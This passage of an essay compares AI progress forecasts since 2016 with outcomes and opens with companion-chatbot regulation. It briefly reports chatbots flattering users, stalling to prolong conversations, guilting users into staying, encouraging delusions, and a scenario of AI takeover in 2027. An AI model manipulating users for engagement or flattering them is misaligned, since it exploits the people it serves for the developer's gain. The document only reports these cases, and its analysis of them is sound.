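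A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 has similar rules on suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In October 2025, two US senators proposed a stricter bill, which would ban companions for minors.

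The rules on suicide address a definite danger. Reminding users after three hours that they are talking to a machine is less promising, because someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would never get the reminder. Most users already know it is a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary did in the 1960s.

Few of these rules deal with a company's interest in keeping people attached. An early version of the California bill would have barred companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. China's internet regulator addressed the problem more directly in draft rules of December 2025, which would forbid developers from designing products to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since a company can describe the same feature as good companionship or as a way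 to create dependence. Inspectors could at least ask what the developers had measured, and whether they had checked if users were seeing less of their friends.

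## Whether forecasts made since 2016 repeat the old errors

Most early forecasters expected machines to converse decades before they did, but since 2016 forecasters have often expected advances later than they came. In 2016, AI researchers predicted dates that were slightly too late for most language tasks, and in 2022 they said tasks that ChatGPT could do within months were still years away. Other recent forecasters have predicted some test scores closely, but they underestimated how much people would use and pay for chatbots and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

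### Language tasks in the 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, with a few dozen people answering about each task. Some gave the year by which they thought a task had a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible by a fixed year. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A median forecast here is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent.

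The table compares the median forecasts for language tasks with the dates when machines could do them. The first four dates come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay by the writer Scott Alexander, and the others are rougher estimates. Minus signs mark forecasts that were too late.

| Task | Median forecast | Roughly when met | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2023 | 2022 | −1 |
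| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Write a school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | 2023 | −3 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | 2023–24 | −1 to 0 |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022–25 | −2 to 1 |
| Read aloud as well as a voice actor | 2025 | About 2025 | About 0 |
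| Serve bank customers by telephone | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |

The forecasts were about two years too late on average, with each range counted at its midpoint and telephone banking excluded. The language forecasts on the published chart of RAND's 1964 medians were about 35 years too early.

The first two dates are probably too early. ChatGPT couldn't search the web in 2022 and often made up facts, so it probably didn't beat an expert who could look things up. If those dates move to 2024, when OpenAI added a search function, the average error falls to a little over one year. Telephone banking is even harder to date. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had announced after introducing a voice bot, because it still needed the staff. That bank's system fell short, but a better one may have been feasible.

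Alexander gives 2023 as the median forecast for when AI could write a school essay, and calls it exactly right. Grace and colleagues give 2026, apparently because they combined the answers to two versions of the question. By Alexander's count, the surveyed researchers' forecasts were too early for six of the 32 tasks and too late for six, which suggests no general bias in either direction.

The errors followed a pattern, though. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, points out that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. The researchers had expected a program to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019 and a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by 2022. Neither had happened when Alexander scored the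 survey in 2023.

### Why the 2022 survey did worse

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. When Alexander scored it the following year, machines had done nine of the tasks, all earlier than the median forecast. For eight of the nine, the researchers surveyed had thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening so soon.

Three of the nine tasks had already been done when the researchers answered. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that was 2027. Some researchers may have assumed that every task on the list was still unsolved. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT first managed about three months later. The median forecasts for those were between four and ten years away.

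Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that human-level AI is always forecast to be about thirty years away. A researcher who had a date in mind would give the same year in 2016 and 2022, while one who always picked the same number of years would give a year six years later. The typical median moved three years later, halfway between the two. Donald Michie's respondents may have reasoned the same way in 1972, when most of them put human-level intelligence fifty or more years away.

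The forecasts for human-level AI also depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers, conducted in 2023. The median date for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. The date for tasks had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then came forward 13 years in one year. The answers are too unstable to treat any one median as a considered judgement.

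The 2023 survey's forecast for mathematics also seems to have been far too late. Its median date for AI proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish was 2045. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. If those results are good enough for such journals, the forecast was about 19 years too late.

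### Test scores, revenue and public concern

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to check, and they show that general forecasting skill isn't always enough to predict AI progress. In 2021 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, predicted scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to get 13 per cent on hard school mathematics problems and 57 per cent on exam questions from many subjects. Planned Obsolescence gives the actual scores as 50 and 68 per cent.

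The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with a wider range of questions, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards expecting progress too early or too late, because the forecasters' errors cancelled out. They underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They did only slightly better than chance. Prieto also warns that some questions had little to do with AI, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

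Forecasters did better at predicting benchmark results in a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, 421 people took part, most of them fairly new to the field. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
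| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
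| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. FrontierMath was easier to forecast for people who answered late, because OpenAI's o3 model had by then raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent. On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at hacking.

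Part of the error on revenue came from the survey itself. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used an old number for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the right starting point would have given

(16 ÷ 4.7) × 6.4 ≈ 21.8 billion

dollars, which is still almost $9 billion too low. These were people who expected AI to advance unusually fast, and they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also expected concern about technology to rise about fivefold, when it rose by about half.

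A panel of experts questioned in November and December 2025 made the more familiar mistake of underestimating progress on a benchmark. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecast was that AI would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent almost at once, but that was five problems out of 15, so a few lucky solutions could make a large difference.

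Forecasts scored in 2026 overestimated some developments and underestimated others. In April 2025 a group including Alexander and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within about three years. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, estimated that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. By August the organisation's estimate had risen to 70 to 90 per cent, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which lists the forecast of public attention to AI as the scenario's largest error.

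Cotra, by contrast, underestimated the pace of progress. Planned Obsolescence scores ten forecasts that Cotra made in January 2026 and concludes that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected. Progress was furthest ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, where several AI systems got full marks in July in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Cotra had also thought it 80 per cent likely that an AI agent would organise a child's birthday party from start to finish by the end of the year, but in August there was still no clear public example of this.

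### Kokotajlo's forecast of chatbots in daily life

Few of these forecasts cover what chatbots would mean to ordinary people. The most detailed one that does is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), written more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay is an imagined history of AI in which each year follows from the one before. Kokotajlo expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it.

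The essay describes hundreds of millions of people in 2026 who regularly talk to chatbots, "mostly for assistance with things". They order toothpaste, ask whether to wear shorts, and check whether a cover letter sounds professional. Most also have a few open-ended conversations for fun, and many start to treat chatbots as friends.

Kokotajlo was right that many people would use chatbots, but he underestimated how many. ChatGPT alone passed 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and had about 1.2 billion by December 2026. He was also right that people would use chatbots mostly for practical help, according to OpenAI's usage data. His forecast that "many" people would treat chatbots as friends is imprecise, but the 2025 surveys of American adults and teenagers found enough companionship to count it as met.

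He also predicted that assistants and entertainment chatbots would merge, because people would like having both in one program. That has largely happened, since most people who want emotional support from a machine now use a general-purpose chatbot. Samuel, Licklider, Colby and Frude had each described only one or two of these uses.

The essay was less accurate about how chatbots would spread. Kokotajlo expected growth to slow in 2024 because most people who enjoyed talking to chatbots would already be using them, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2023 and December 2024. He said in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "slightly underestimated" how widely people would use AI. He had also expected chatbots to play video games with their users, and hadn't worked out how much it would cost for a model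 to process so many images.

His main social forecast was that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political territories. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he thought the true amount of propaganda was hard to measure. The essay contains almost nothing about the harms that have since led to lawsuits and new laws, such as chatbots encouraging delusions or failing users who are thinking of suicide. It mentions a stereotype of a man whose only friend is a chatbot, but mainly as a reason the hype would fade.

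Kokotajlo came close to describing a real problem when he imagined a company that trains a chatbot to prolong conversations, notices that it is "blatantly stalling" and quickly corrects it. In April 2025, OpenAI did withdraw an update within days because it made ChatGPT too flattering. Companies may have had less reason to correct companion apps that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye, because longer conversations could be good for business.

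In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader scored the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. Of 35 claims, 19 were fully right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Claims about technology did better than those about society. One person did the scoring in about an hour, so another reader might well reach different totals.

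Kokotajlo's essay is also a poor guide to how well such forecasts usually do, because people tend to remember forecasts that got a lot right, like his, or a lot wrong, like Simon's. He later wrote that the essay's unpublished next chapter had AI taking over in 2027. That prediction came from the same reasoning as his predictions about chatbots, so it also matters in judging how good the reasoning was.

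### Whether past bias predicts today's bias

The recent record contains less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Of the nine tasks that machines had done by the time Alexander scored the 2022 survey, three were already done and ChatGPT accounted for five of the others. One product therefore settled most of the real forecasts. If researchers had been equally likely to be early or late on each of six unrelated tasks, the chance of being late on all of them would be

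(1/2)^6 ≈ 1.6 per cent

But if the five tasks that ChatGPT managed count as one surprise, there are only two independent results, and the chance rises to 25 per cent.

The forecasters overlap as well. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, which largely asked about developments that mattered to the *AI 2027* team. The AI Futures Project helped Epoch AI write up the results and also graded its own scenario. Outsiders can check the graders' published numbers, but people who share a view of AI may also overlook the same things.

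Short forecasts are hard to compare with long ones. A one-year forecast can't be 38 years too early by the end of the year, as Samuel's forecast of free conversation was. It helps to divide the time a forecaster allowed by the time events actually took. Turing allowed 50 years for a machine to pass his test, and it took about 75:

50 ÷ 75 ≈ 67 per cent

On this measure, his forecast was about as far off as *AI 2027* appeared to be in February 2026, though his missed by 25 years and *AI 2027* by months. The comparison is loose because the *AI 2027* figure averages many quantities, but it suggests that recent forecasters may seem more accurate partly because they don't look as far ahead. Prieto found that forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were no less accurate on longer-running questions, but most of those ran for only a couple of years.

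Benchmarks like mathematics contests are also a poor measure of social effects, such as whether a year of talking to a program makes people lonelier. None of the 11 questions in the AI Digest survey asked about loneliness or attachment. The closest was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, and Epoch AI couldn't score that question because OpenAI stopped rating the risk. The good median forecasts for FrontierMath are therefore no reason to trust the same people's views on companionship.

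It is tempting to correct a modern forecast for the mistakes of the past. Simon, Samuel and the RAND panels were too optimistic, the argument goes, so anyone who expects rapid progress now probably is too. But the old forecasts that people remember are a skewed sample, as Muehlhauser found, and a correction based on them could have gone badly wrong. RAND's science panel expected automatic translators in eight years, and on the published chart they took 51, or 6.4 times as long. Someone who applied the same correction to the 2016 forecast for school essays would have got

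9.6 × 6.4 ≈ 61 years

and expected machines to write them in about 2077. The uncorrected forecast was only about three years out.

Moving forecasts earlier to correct for bias is no safer than moving them later. A reader who decided after the 2022 survey that experts always expect progress too late would have moved the dates in *AI 2027* even earlier, making them less accurate. Alexander objects to both corrections because forecasters already know about these biases and try to allow for them. People tend to notice only the bias that supports what they already believe, so those who expect slow progress remember the hype, while those who expect fast progress remember the advances that came sooner than predicted.

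Alexander's objection is strongest against a correction based on other people's forecasts about different questions in different decades. A forecaster who keeps making the same mistake on the same kind of question should adjust. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the 2021 benchmark contest, expected slower progress in mathematics than the superforecasters did. According to Planned Obsolescence, he made new forecasts in 2022 for the following year, and both results fell near the middle of his predicted range.

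Comparing the causes of old and recent errors is more useful than comparing their direction. Samuel's forecast was too early because conversation depended on a method that nobody had found. By the 2020s companies had the method, and forecasters had to judge how much those companies would spend on larger versions of it. According to Planned Obsolescence, experts and superforecasters in a late 2022 tournament both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million to train.
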